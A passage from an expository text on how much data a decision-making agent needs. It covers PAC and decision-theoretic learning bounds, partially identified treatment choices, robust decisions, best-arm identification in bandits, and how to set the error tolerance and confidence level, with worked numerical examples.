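The operator can avoid this problem by considering only 50 schedules: 0.01, 0.03, and so on up to 0.99. Every possible schedule is within 0.01 of one of these, so restricting the choice lowers utility by at most 0.01. That leaves a tolerance of 0.04 for choosing among the 50, and the formula gives 9,502 days.

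*Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies* (Russell, 2020) builds on David Haussler's 1992 decision-theoretic version of PAC learning, which extends this approach to sets of decision rules. A decision rule chooses an action after seeing some information, such as a weather forecast, and a loss function measures how bad each action is for each outcome. The theory replaces an infinite set of rules with a finite cover, a list of rules such that every rule in the set performs almost the same as one on the list. The list may depend on the sample, because two rules only have to perform similarly on that sample.

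The pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension from yes-or-no labels to numerical losses, limits how long the list has to be. Given d data points and a loss threshold for each, the class shatters the points if, for every subset of them, it contains a rule whose loss is above the threshold on exactly the points in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the largest d for which some choice of points and thresholds allows this. For example, the class of all weighted sums of d linearly independent features has pseudo-dimension d.

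If the pseudo-dimension is finite, the class has uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the average losses of all the rules are simultaneously close to their expected losses. The number of data points needed grows at most like (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², but the constants can be very large. The grid operator's set of schedules has pseudo-dimension 2, and an early explicit version of the bound gives about 3.6 million days. The list of 50 schedules needs 9,502 days, so it is worth looking for a direct argument before using a general bound.

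### Learning without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is sufficient for learning but not necessary. If a set of decision rules, however complex, includes one that always earns the highest possible utility, the agent can choose that rule without any data, even if the other rules' average utilities in the data never all become accurate.

*PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) gives less artificial examples. In scenario decision-making, an agent must make a decision that satisfies random constraints from an unknown distribution. It samples some constraints and picks a decision that satisfies all of them. The decision's risk is the probability that it violates a new constraint. An algorithm is PAC if one sample size keeps the risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

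One of their examples is a planner that needs a path from a start to a target. A fixed obstacle lies below these two points, and a barrier stands between them at a random angle. The planner samsome positions of the barrier. The algorithm is PAC if the planner takes the shortest parabola that avoids everything it has sampled, but not if it takes the shortest such path of any shape.

The parabola works because a single sampled barrier, one that the parabola touches, determines the whole path. This is an example of compression: the algorithm would make the same decision from a small part of its sample. To see why that helps, suppose that the parabola determined by the third barrier has a risk above ε. The other n − 1 barriers don't affect which parabola this is, so it avoids all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−1). Adding up this probability over the n barriers that could determine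 the path, and allowing for the case where no barrier affects it, gives

n(1 − ε)^(n−1) + (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

For ε = δ = 0.05, 159 sampled barriers are enough, even though there are infinitely many parabolas. The number is small partly because the chosen path never hits a sampled barrier, and a path with a risk above 5% is unlikely to avoid 158 barriers by chance.

A scenario algorithm is also PAC if the decisions it can return have a finite VC dimension, when each decision is treated as a rule that labels constraints as satisfied or violated. Berger and Jungers prove that neither compression nor a finite VC dimension is necessary. One counterexample is a convex optimisation problem in the plane, which is PAC although the VC dimension is infinite. In another, each constraint forbids one whole number, and the algorithm returns one plus the sum of all the forbidden numbers in its sample. Its answer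 depends on the whole sample, so compression is impossible. But any whole number violates at most one constraint, so the VC dimension is 1 and the algorithm is PAC.

They also propose that every PAC algorithm must have a finite dVC dimension. An algorithm shatters a set of constraints if, for every sample from the set, its decision satisfies the sampled constraints and violates all the others in the set. If it can shatter a set of 2n equally likely constraints, its decision after a sample of n violates at least half of them, so the risk is at least 1/2. This argument is similar to the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. The shortest-path planner can shatter sets of any size, so its dVC dimension is infinite.

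However, a finite dVC dimension doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is PAC. The VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable for yes-or-no prediction, but Berger and Jungers leave open what the corresponding test is for scenario algorithms.

### Data that never identify the environment

Sometimes more data can't settle which decision is best. Suppose a hospital's records show that 58% of patients recover under treatment A. Under treatment B, 50% are known to have recovered and 30% are known not to have, but the hospital lost contact with the other 20%. B's recovery rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. More records of the same kind would make these percentages more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the patients it lost contact with recovered.

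An environment where B's recovery rate is 50% and one where it is 70% produce the same data, so their overlap is 1 at every sample size. If all patients have to get the same treatment, A falls short by 0.12 in the 70% environment and B falls short by 0.08 in the 50% environment. For ε = 0.05, any rule's failure probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to at least 1, and the class isn't learnable.

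Economists say that B's recovery rate is only partially identified. For such problems, Russell uses the maximin policy as the benchmark instead of the best policy in the true environment. The maximin policy is the one with the highest worst-case utility over all environments that fit the distribution of the data. In the hospital example this is A, with a worst case of 0.58 compared with 0.50 for B.

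He measures the quality of a decision rule d by a number c_n(d, κ), where n is the sample size and κ is the confidence level, so κ = 1 − δ. It is the smallest c such that, for every distribution of the data,

Pr[worst-case utility of d's choice ≥ highest worst-case utility − c] ≥ κ.

For example, c_n(d, 0.95) = 0.05 means that, with probability at least 95%, the chosen policy's worst case is at most 0.05 below the best worst case available. Russell calls a policy space learnable if, for every c above zero and every κ below 1, there is a finite sample size at which some rule comes within c of the best worst case with probability at least κ, for every distribution.

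The hospital's problem is learnable by this definition. If the hospital counts every lost patient as not having recovered, each treatment's worst-case utility is an average of numbers between 0 and 1. The formula for K = 2 then applies, and 3,506 records for each treatment are enough to bring c_n(d, 0.95) to 0.05 or less. But the hospital would still choose A, and its real shortfall would be 0.12 if B's recovery rate is 70%. The guarantee covers only the part of the shortfall that comes from the finite sample.

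Some policy spaces may not be learnable even with this benchmark. In one of Russell's examples, an outcome depends on sin(Z/θ), where Z is a characteristic the policy can change and θ is unknown. If θ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the curve can oscillate arbitrarily fast, and possibly no finite amount of data is enough to approximate it. His sufficient condition for learnability rules out such cases by limiting how quickly the size of a finite cover grows as the approximation becomes finer. He also derives guarantees that hold whether or not the space is learnable, and a policymaker can calculate them after seeing the data.

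The choice of benchmark can change the decision. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, favour minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall instead of maximising the worst-case utility. Under minimax regret, the hospital in the example would choose B, because B's largest shortfall is 0.08 and A's is 0.12. If the hospital can divide its patients, giving B to 60% of them and A to the rest limits the shortfall to 0.048 in either case, so the hospital can meet the original tolerance of 0.05 without knowing which treatment is better.

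### When data make a robust decision worse

An agent that chooses by the worst case can also decide without data. Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, asks when using data is sure to give a higher expected utility in the true environment than ignoring it. The observations in his setting are independent, but their probabilities can differ from one to the next.

His main example is a streaming service deciding how strongly to recommend a film. Either every user likes it with probability 1/3, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, in any mix. A strong recommendation earns 2 if the user likes the film and −1 if not, while a mild one earns 1/2 or 0. Without data, the service considers the worst case, a probability of 1/3. A strong recommendation then earns 0 on average and a mild one earns 1/6, so the service chooses the mild one.

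Suppose the true probability is 1/3, and the service keeps only the environments that make the observed results most likely. If one user in three likes the film, the true environment gives the results for each group of three a probability of 1/3 × (2/3)², or about 0.148. An environment in which the user who liked the film was certain to like it, and the other two each had a 3/5 chance of liking it, gives 1 × (2/5)², or 0.16. The service therefore rules out the true environment, switches to the strong recommendation and earns 0 instead of 1/6. More data don't help, because each new user adds another probability that can be adjusted to fit the results.

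Cheng proves that the set of environments the agent keeps must include the true one, apart from a technical allowance for mixtures. Otherwise, using the data makes the agent worse off in some choice between a risky option and a fixed payoff. With enough data, the service can meet this condition by keeping every environment whose average probability is close to the share of users who liked the film.

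Keeping the truth is enough to avoid a worse decision if the problem is monotone. A problem is monotone if every option's payoff is a common payoff multiplied by a non-negative number, plus a constant. The choice between strong and mild recommendations is monotone, since both do better when more users like the film.

When a service chooses between showing a film and removing it, ruling out false possibilities can lead to a worse decision. Suppose showing the film earns 1 if the user likes it and −1 if not, while removing it earns 0 if the user would have liked it and 1 if not. Without data, the service removes the film because the worst-case expected payoff is 0 for removing it and −1/3 for showing it. If the data correctly rule out a 1/3 probability of a user liking the film, the worst case for showing it rises to 1/5 while the worst case for removing it stays at 0, so the service shows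 it. But if every user's probability of liking the film is 3/5, showing it earns 1/5 on average, and removing it would have earned 2/5.

Cheng proves that data are guaranteed to prevent this in every decision problem only if they effectively identify the true environment. A weaker guarantee holds in every problem. If the agent does not rule out the true environment, its expected utility is at least the worst-case utility of the decision it would have made without data, which is 0 for the film.

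The sample-size formula assumes that past and future data have the same distribution. Without this assumption, more data may not eliminate the agent's shortfall. Cheng's paper gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads on each toss depends 90% on a fixed property of the coin and 10% on something that can change arbitrarily between tosses. After very many tosses, 55% of them heads, the probability of heads on the next toss could still be anywhere from 45% to 65%. Betting on heads has the better worst case, but its shortfall could be as large as 0.1 however many tosses the agent has seen.

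### Scoring rules by their expected loss

Dominitz and Manski argue that machine learning should replace its usual practice of testing a trained predictor on held-out data with Wald's approach, which scores a rule by its average loss over all the samples it might have received. A held-out test evaluates the predictor trained on the sample that happened to arrive, whereas Wald's approach evaluates the training procedure before any data come in. The PAC requirement also evaluates the procedure in advance, but it considers the probability that the shortfall exceeds ε instead of the average shortfall.

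The two criteria can give very different sample sizes. In the coin bet, 11 tosses keep the expected shortfall of majority vote below 0.05 for every coin, while the PAC requirement with ε = δ = 0.05 takes about 1,080. After 11 tosses, the worst case is a coin that lands heads (or tails) about 61% of the time. Majority vote bets on the wrong side of this coin about 22% of the time, and the shortfall is then 0.22. Its expected shortfall is just under 0.05, but someone who makes the bet only once may not find that reassuring. After 1,080 tosses, the largest expected shortfall is about 0.005.

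The PAC requirement does not measure how bad the failures are. Two rules that each fail in 5% of samples, one with a shortfall of 0.06 and the other with a shortfall of 1, both meet it, although the second is much worse on average. An expected-loss criterion distinguishes between them, and it suits an agent that makes many similar decisions whose losses add up.

Much of the work on statistical treatment rules uses Wald's approach to choose treatments from trial data. According to Dominitz and Manski, this work has mostly studied randomised trials whose only problem is a limited sample, but researchers are paying more attention to flawed trials and observational data. Wald's theory can include such problems in the state of nature. For example, a state can specify both the population that supplied the data and the population the clinic will treat, and these may differ. However, the largest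 expected loss over all such states is often hard to compute.

Russell knew of no formal attempt to connect statistical decision theory with statistical learning theory. He prefers a PAC-style criterion partly because results such as Hoeffding's inequality then apply directly, which makes it easier to say how well a particular rule has done after the data are collected.

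## Calculating the sample size when the agent chooses what to observe

In a bandit problem, such as a clinic running its own trial, the agent sees only the payoff of the action it tries, so it has to collect separate data to estimate each action's average payoff. When each data point showed every action's payoff, the formula gave a sample size of 4,794 for ten actions and ε = δ = 0.05. By the same formula, the agent now needs 4,794 trials of each action, or 47,940 in all.

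### Equal sampling

The simplest procedure is to try every action equally often and choose the one with the highest average payoff. Each action's payoffs come from separate trials, so the errors in the averages are independent. After n trials of each action, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a given bad action has a higher average than the best one to e^(−nε²), compared with e^(−nε²/2) for correlated payoffs. With K − 1 bad actions, ln((K − 1)/δ)/ε² trials of each action are enough. For ten actions, this is 2,078 trials each, or 20,780 in all, which is fewer than 47,940. A normal approximation gives about 1,170 trials of each action.

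The number of trials per action grows like ln K, so the total grows like K ln K. With a million actions, equal sampling takes 6,725 trials of each, or 6.7 billion altogether. When the agent could see every payoff, 14,004 data points were enough.

Equal sampling also tries a hopeless action as often as a promising one. An agent can avoid this by adapting to its results, but Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026) point out in *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* that for unrelated actions, adaptive sampling improves on a fixed schedule by only a logarithmic factor in the worst case. A fixed schedule is also simpler, and the agent can run all of it in parallel.

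### Successive elimination

*Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) describes a procedure that drops actions once they are clearly worse than another. In each round, the agent tries every remaining action once. It then drops any action whose average reward is below the highest average by more than twice a margin of error, which shrinks as the agent collects more data.

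The margin has to be wider than for a single comparison, because the agent checks the averages after every round and each check is another chance to be misled. If the margin after t rounds is √(ln(4Kt²/δ)/(2t)), then with probability at least 1 − δ every average stays within the margin of its true value in all rounds, and in that case the agent never eliminates the best action. Even-Dar and colleagues use a somewhat wider margin.

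The basic procedure stops when only one action is left, which can take arbitrarily long if the top two are nearly tied. An agent with an error tolerance can also stop once it has tried each remaining action often enough for equal sampling to be reliable, and then choose the one with the highest average. It can allow half of δ for dropping the best action and half for making a bad choice at this cutoff.

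The three web designs from earlier retain 90%, 50% and 10% of users. With ε = δ = 0.05, the cutoff is 400 × ln(2/0.025), or 1,753 users per design, and the margin after t rounds is √(ln(480t²)/(2t)). For simplicity, we assume that the averages match the true rates.

- After 43 rounds, the margin is 0.399. The 10% design is 0.8 below the leader, which is just over twice the margin, so the agent drops it.
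- After 211 rounds, the margin is just under 0.2. The 50% design is 0.4 below the leader, so the agent drops it too and stops.

The total is 43 + 211 + 211, or 465 users. Equal sampling would have taken 4,428.

If the designs retain 90%, 89% and 10%, the agent still drops the worst one after 43 rounds, but the other two reach the cutoff and the total is 3,549 users. If all three are nearly tied, no design drops out and the total is 5,259, which is more than equal sampling needs because half of δ is allocated to the repeated checks. The site's owner doesn't know the rates beforehand, so they must plan for 5,259 users even though 465 may be enough. In this example, the agent is likely to drop a design before the cutoff only if it is at least about 0.16 worse than the best, which is three times the tolerance.

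### Median elimination

Equal sampling needs the ln K factor to ensure that none of the K − 1 bad actions has a higher average than the best one. Even-Dar and colleagues remove this factor with a second procedure, median elimination. In each round, the agent tries all the surviving actions equally often and drops those with averages below the median, so a good action only has to stay in the top half.

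Each round has its own error tolerance and failure probability, ε₁ and δ₁ in the first round. The agent tries each action (4/ε₁²) ln(3/δ₁) times. The best action's average then falls more than ε₁/2 below its true mean with probability at most δ₁/3. If it doesn't fall that low, each action that is more than ε₁ worse than the best has a higher average with probability at most δ₁/3. On average, at most a fraction δ₁/3 of the actions do so, and by Markov's inequality the chance that at least half do is at most 2δ₁/3. So with probability at least 1 − δ₁, the best survivor is within ε₁ of the best action at the start of the round. None of these bounds depends on the number of actions.

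The first round uses a tolerance of ε/4 and a failure probability of δ/2. Each later round multiplies the tolerance by 3/4 and halves the failure probability, so over any number of rounds the tolerances add up to at most ε and the failure probabilities to at most δ. For eight actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the schedule is as follows.

| Round | Actions | Tolerance | Failure probability | Trials per action | Trials in the round |
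|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 122,560 | 980,480 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0094 | 0.0125 | 249,430 | 997,720 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0070 | 0.00625 | 499,513 | 999,026 |

From one round to the next, the number of actions halves while 1/ε₁² grows by a factor of 16/9. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, the number of samples per round is therefore multiplied by 8/9 each time, and the total over all rounds is at most a constant times (K/ε²) ln(1/δ).

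That constant is so large that the three rounds take almost 3 million trials, while equal sampling would take 15,816. Hoeffding's inequality would allow half as many trials per round, for a total of about 1.5 million. The total is so high mainly because the schedule reserves some of the tolerance for later rounds, which never happen when there are few actions. Hassidim, Kupfer and Singer (2020) calculate in *An Optimal Elimination Algorithm for Learning a Best Arm* that equal sampling needs fewer trials than median elimination whenever there are fewer than 2^1500 actions, so median elimination as it stands is unsuitable for choosing a sample size.

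Hassidim and colleagues' own procedure drops actions much faster. After (2/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials, an action's average is too high by ε/2 with probability at most δ, so only about a fraction δ of the bad actions should look that much better than they are. The agent can therefore keep slightly more than a fraction δ of the actions instead of half. With δ = 0.05, the first round removes about 95% of them, and the later rounds add few trials. As the number of actions grows, a refined version needs only about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) trials per action, which is 600 for ε = δ = 0.05. Hassidim and colleagues prove that no elimination procedure can do much better. They use equal sampling when there are fewer than 100,000 actions.

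### Why every action needs many trials

*The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that no procedure can improve on the order of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials if the actions are unrelated. The bound applies even to the average number of trials, and to agents that use earlier results to decide what to try next and when to stop.

The proof depends on whether the agent would notice a change in one action's payoff. Suppose there are ten actions with payoffs of 0 or 1. Action 0 pays off slightly more than 55% of the time and the other nine 50% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent has to choose action 0. Now change action 7 so that it pays off slightly more than 60% of the time. The agent has to choose action 7 instead, but only trials of action 7 provide evidence of the change. If the agent rarely tries action 7 in the original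 environment, it will probably see similar results in the new one and wrongly choose action 0 again. The same argument applies to each of the nine actions that originally pay off 50% of the time, so the agent has to try all of them many times.

Their theorem applies only when δ is below about 0.0046, and its constants are very loose. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.004, it requires an average of only about four trials per action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a tighter bound that also works for δ = 0.05. To choose action 0 at least 95% of the time in one environment and at most 5% of the time in the other, the agent needs data with an average divergence of at least 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65. Each trial of action 7 contributes 0.0204, so the agent has to try it about 130 times on average. Equal sampling needs about 1,170 trials per action by the normal approximation, so the true requirement lies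 between these two figures, which differ by a factor of nine.

An agent doesn't necessarily need less data if it has to succeed only on average over a prior. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove a bound of the same order for a prior that gives the original environment a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest equally among the changed ones.

An agent that knows the best action's payoff rate needs fewer trials on average. In the example, the best rate is 55% in one environment and 60% in the other, so an agent that knew the rate would know whether to keep looking. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a procedure for such an agent. It finds a candidate with a quick and fairly unreliable search, tests only that candidate, and starts again if the candidate's average payoff is too far below the known best rate. The average number of trials is then of order (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² instead of (K/ε²) ln(1/δ), because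 only the test has to be highly reliable. However, an unlucky agent may have to repeat the search many times, and any procedure with a fixed maximum number of trials still needs a maximum of order (K/ε²) ln(1/δ).

The 1/ε² growth also disappears if the best action always gives a reward of 1. An action that fails more than 5% of the time is unlikely to get through 100 trials without a failure. If the agent knows that one of ten actions never fails, 104 trials of each, or 1,040 in all, are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. This is the same saving as in the realizable case of supervised prediction.

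### How much large gaps save

Ruling out an action takes about 1/Δ² trials, where Δ is the gap between it and the best action. Actions within the tolerance ε would be acceptable choices, but the agent still has to test them to make sure that none is much better than the one it chooses. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove a lower bound in which each such action, except one, adds a term proportional to 1/ε² and each worse action adds one proportional to 1/Δ². The bound covers actions whose payoff rates aren't too close to 0 or 1.

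*On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (2015) gives a procedure that nearly matches this. Its average number of trials is roughly ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/max(Δ, ε)² over the actions, apart from doubly logarithmic terms. With ε = 0.05, an action that is 0.4 worse than the best therefore needs about 1/64 as many trials as one within the tolerance. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) also replaces Δ with max(Δ, ε). The only change to its algorithm is that it stops at a fixed precision and returns any surviving action.

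For the exact best action, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out the best achievable constant. As δ approaches zero, the average number of trials in environment E is at least about T*(E) ln(1/δ), where

1/T*(E) = max over w of min over E′ of Σ w_a D_a(E, E′).

Here w_a is the share of trials that go to action a, E′ is any environment with a different best action, and D_a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between action a's payoff distributions in E and E′. The agent chooses the shares that give it the most evidence against the E′ that is hardest to rule out. These shares depend on E, which the agent doesn't know, so Garivier and Kaufmann's procedure estimates them from the data and keeps adjusting its trials to match. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) uses this bound as the benchmark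 for newer stopping rules.

For two treatments with recovery rates of 60% and 70%, T* is about 180. Once δ is small, making it ten times smaller therefore requires at least about 420 more patients on average. But the clinic can't use T* to decide how many patients to plan for, because T* depends on the recovery rates the trial is meant to measure, so it must still plan for the worst case.

Some published sample sizes are maximums and others are averages. *Sample complexity* can also mean the number of rounds in which an agent that never stops acting falls short by more than ε. Sukenik and Merlis (2026) use it this way in *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* and warn against confusing it with the number of trials needed to identify a good action.

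### When one action is informative about others

All of these counts change if a trial of one action provides information about others, for example by directly showing their payoffs. *On Interpolating Experts and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, He and Zhang, 2023) divides the actions into groups, and a trial of any action shows the payoffs of every action in its group. For δ = 0.05, the number of trials needed is proportional to the sum of ln(m + 1)/ε² over the groups, where m is the size of the group. Putting a million actions into 1,000 groups of 1,000 reduces the number of trials about a hundredfold, up to a constant factor. *Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs* (Russo, Song and Pacchiano, 2025) studies more general patterns of which payoffs each trial shows, including patterns the agent doesn't know beforehand and ones where it can't see the payoff of the action it tries.

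*Asymptotically-Optimal Gaussian Bandits with Side Observations* (2025) describes an extreme case in which one action always pays zero but shows what every other action would have paid. If only the final decision counts, the agent can try this action 4,794 times and then choose the best of ten others, as if it had seen every payoff from the start. If the payoffs during learning counted too, this would be a poor way to learn, because every try pays zero.

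The agent may also know how the payoffs are related. Suppose an advertiser has a million possible adverts, and the expected payoff of each is a weighted sum of 20 known features with unknown weights. The advertiser only has to learn the 20 weights, and each advert it shows provides evidence about them. For d features, Maiti and colleagues give a fixed schedule of at most order (d ln(1/δ) + d ln K)/ε² trials, so for a given d the number of trials grows at most logarithmically with K.

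They also constructed a set of actions for which adapting to the results saves far more than a logarithmic factor. The set is divided into k separate families, each with its own d unknown weights. Finding a near-optimal action in every family takes on the order of kd²/ε² trials, but estimating the best payoff in every family takes only kd/ε². An agent can therefore estimate these payoffs first and then search only the family with the highest estimate, which takes on the order of (kd + d²)/ε² trials in total. With 100 families and 100 weights in each, this is 50 times fewer trials, ignoring constants.

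A single payoff can reveal the best action, as in the earlier class where action 0 identified the environment. Brukhim and colleagues construct a family of noiseless classes in which the payoff of one special action encodes which of the other actions is best. The agent tries the special action and then the action that this payoff encodes. Whichever of the two pays more is the best action overall, so two trials are enough however many actions there are.

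Noise made that earlier class unlearnable, but when the number of actions is finite, it only increases the number of trials needed. In another of their classes, a special action again identifies the best of K others, and a single trial is enough if the noise is very small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs on the order of K^(2/3) trials, up to a logarithmic factor, even if it is allowed to fail with probability 1/4. Its best strategy is to repeat the special action until about K^(2/3) candidates remain, then try those one by one. For a million actions, K^(2/3) is 10,000.

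If the class allows every combination of payoffs, the agent learns nothing about one action by trying another. The number of trials needed then grows in proportion to K even without noise, as Hanneke and Yang note in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*. The same was true when only one action gave a payoff.

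## Setting the error tolerance and the confidence level

The examples so far have mostly set both the error tolerance ε and the failure probability δ to 0.05, but the sample size is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. For ten actions whose payoffs are all visible, the formula (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ) gives 4,794 data points at ε = δ = 0.05. Dividing δ by 50, to 0.001, raises this to 7,923. Halving ε, with δ still at 0.05, raises it to 19,173.

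To make failure less likely, the agent needs more evidence about differences it can already detect. If a bad action is slightly more than ε worse than the best, the chance that it still looks better after n data points is at most e^(−nε²/2). This bound falls exponentially in n, so at ε = 0.05 about 1,842 more data points are enough to cut δ tenfold. Halving ε takes four times as much data, because the agent has to detect differences half as large and the random error in an average shrinks only like 1/√n. With 19,173 data points, the agent could instead keep ε at 0.05 and reduce the failure probability to less than one in a billion.

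When the best action never fails, the sample size grows only like 1/ε, so halving ε merely doubles it.

### Balancing the two

When utilities lie between 0 and 1, a PAC guarantee keeps the expected shortfall at or below ε + δ. A designer can use this bound to compare settings of ε and δ.

| ε | δ | Data points | Bound on expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4,794 | 0.1 |
| 0.094 | 0.006 | 1,837 | 0.1 |
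| 0.025 | 0.05 | 19,173 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 7,923 | 0.051 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 13,449 | 0.050001 |

Setting ε and δ equal requires more data than necessary. If the designer wants the bound ε + δ to be 0.1, choosing ε ≈ 0.094 and δ ≈ 0.006 minimizes the sample size and takes less than half the data needed when both are 0.05. For a given ε + δ, the sample size is lowest when δ = ε/(2 ln(2K/δ)). In this example δ is about a sixteenth of ε, and the ratio changes only slowly with ε and the number of actions.

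Reducing δ far below this level achieves little. Going from 0.001 to one in a million takes 5,526 more data points and lowers the bound by only 0.001. A smaller δ may still be worthwhile if failure has consequences that the utility scale leaves out. For example, a clinic might lose its licence for choosing a bad treatment. If losing the licence is 100 times as bad as the worst outcome on the scale, the clinic should make δ roughly 100 times smaller, which takes about 3,700 more data points at ε = 0.05.

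The bound ε + δ is often pessimistic, because it assumes that every failure is as bad as possible. When an agent that picks the action with the highest average fails, its choice is usually only slightly worse than the tolerance allows. In the coin bet, the largest expected shortfall after 1,080 tosses was about 0.005, not 0.1. A designer who cares only about the expected shortfall should calculate it directly.

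### Dividing the failure probability over many decisions

An agent that makes 100 separate decisions, each with a 5% chance of failure, will fail about five times on average. If the decisions use independent data, the chance that all of them succeed may be as low as 0.6%. To keep the chance of any failure to at most 5%, the agent can allow each decision a failure probability of 0.05/100, or 0.0005. By the union bound, this works even if the decisions share data. In the ten-action example, each decision then requires 8,478 data points instead of 4,794.

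The shares of δ can be unequal. If data cost more for some decisions than for others, the total cost is lowest when each decision's share is proportional to its cost per data point.

If the agent doesn't know how many decisions it will make, it can allow the i-th decision a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), because these shares add up to δ over an infinite sequence. The first decision then requires 5,348 data points and the millionth requires 26,898, so even a very long sequence is feasible.

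Dividing δ among the decisions makes sense if a single failure would spoil the whole sequence, as when each decision builds on the previous ones. A clinic that makes 100 unrelated choices, where the losses add up, may reasonably accept a few failures and use its data to reduce ε instead.

### Making a moderately reliable learner highly reliable

Some learners have only a weak guarantee, such as a bound on their expected shortfall. Suppose the expected shortfall after m data points is at most 1/√m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the shortfall exceeds ε is at most the expected shortfall divided by ε. Reaching ε = δ = 0.05 this way requires an expected shortfall of at most 0.0025, which takes 160,000 data points. Lowering δ to 0.001 with the same ε takes 400 million.

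Running the learner several times takes much less data. After 6,400 data points its expected shortfall is at most 0.0125, so with probability at least 1/2 its shortfall is at most 0.025. The agent runs it six times on separate blocks of 6,400, and the chance that all six shortfalls exceed 0.025 is at most 1/64. It then compares the six candidate decisions on fresh data and picks the one with the highest average payoff. If each data point shows what all six would have earned, 16,955 are enough to come within 0.025 of the best candidate with probability 97.5%. For δ = 0.05, the whole procedure uses 55,355 data points. For δ = 0.001, it needs eleven runs and a larger comparison, which together use 102,092.

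*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) gives a general method that runs a learner with a one-half chance of success about log₂(2/δ) times, then validates the resulting candidates on fresh data. The data must be fresh because a candidate may look good on the data it was trained on only by luck. In *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015), where the learner must also protect the privacy of the people in its data, the same approach replaces a factor of 1/δ with ln(1/δ). *From low probability to high confidence in stochastic convex optimization* (2019) likewise obtains high confidence with an overhead that grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

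A success rate below one half can be enough if the learner is run repeatedly. At a 10% success rate, the chance that 36 independent runs all fail is less than 2.5%. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) notes that for ordinary yes-or-no prediction, any constant failure probability below 1 is enough to start from, but leaves open whether this also holds in the more general setting it studies.

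Validation needs more data when the agent sees only the payoff of the action it tries. The agent can test each candidate separately, or it can choose actions at random and use each result to evaluate every candidate that would have made the same choice. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) takes the second approach for a learner that must give one of several acceptable answers. With k possible answers, a random guess matches a given candidate's answer one time in k, so the number of validation examples grows in proportion to k.

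The same paper shows that a bound on average error can be a much weaker starting point when the benchmark is not the best possible result, because a learner may sometimes beat the benchmark and these good runs can offset many bad ones in the average. For ε = δ = 0.05, the paper's procedure uses 197 runs in this case, compared with three when a perfect hypothesis exists. In a decision problem, the benchmark is the best available decision, so the shortfall is never negative and good runs can't offset bad ones in this way.

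Repetition helps only if failures come from bad luck in the data. The agent that averaged over a prior would fail on every run when the rewarded action was number 6. Rerunning a deterministic learner on the same data doesn't help either, since it will give the same answer. A learner with one large data set can split it into blocks, but only if each block is big enough for a run. An agent that learns by acting also needs the environment to return to its original condition before each run. A clinic can meet this requirement by recruiting new patients, but a company can't launch the same product twice to the same customers.

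### When the agent keeps acting

With a fixed error tolerance ε, an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly can satisfy its PAC guarantee and still fall short of the best choice by ε/2 in every round, forever, as Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017). Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have found a decision within the tolerance. If a clinic with ε = 0.05 settles on a treatment with a recovery rate 0.04 below the best, it meets its requirement, but about 400 fewer of its next 10,000 patients will recover than with the best treatment.

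For an agent that never stops acting, let N(ε) be the number of rounds in which its shortfall exceeds ε. An ordinary PAC guarantee limits this number for one chosen ε:

Pr[N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ)] ≥ 1 − δ.

Uniform-PAC, which Dann and colleagues introduced, requires the limit to hold for every ε at once:

Pr[for all ε > 0, N(ε) ≤ F(ε, δ)] ≥ 1 − δ.

F must be polynomial in 1/ε and ln(1/δ). If F is 100/ε² when δ = 0.05, for example, then in at least 95% of runs the agent has at most 10,000 rounds with a shortfall above 0.1, at most 40,000 above 0.05 and at most a million above 0.01. The agent's shortfall therefore converges to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. A separate PAC guarantee for each ε would not be enough, because different runs could fail for each ε, and together they could make up much more than a fraction δ of all runs.

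*Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) proves a guarantee of this type for problems with many steps. It covers all tolerances above a certain floor. For a tolerance ε above that floor, the number of rounds that do worse than the tolerance allows grows like 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Why PAC and regret bounds don't imply each other

An agent that always falls short by ε/2 meets a PAC guarantee for a fixed ε, but its regret after T rounds is εT/2, which grows in proportion to T. A designer who knows T in advance can choose ε to suit it. If the PAC bound is proportional to 1/ε², the best choice limits regret to the order of T^(2/3), whereas the best achievable order is usually √T. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are 10,000 and 1,000.

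A good regret bound doesn't imply a PAC bound either. Suppose an agent makes the worst possible decision in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best decision in all others. Its regret after T rounds is at most √T, yet it makes infinitely many serious mistakes. Dann and colleagues object to using regret in medical applications partly because a few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects.

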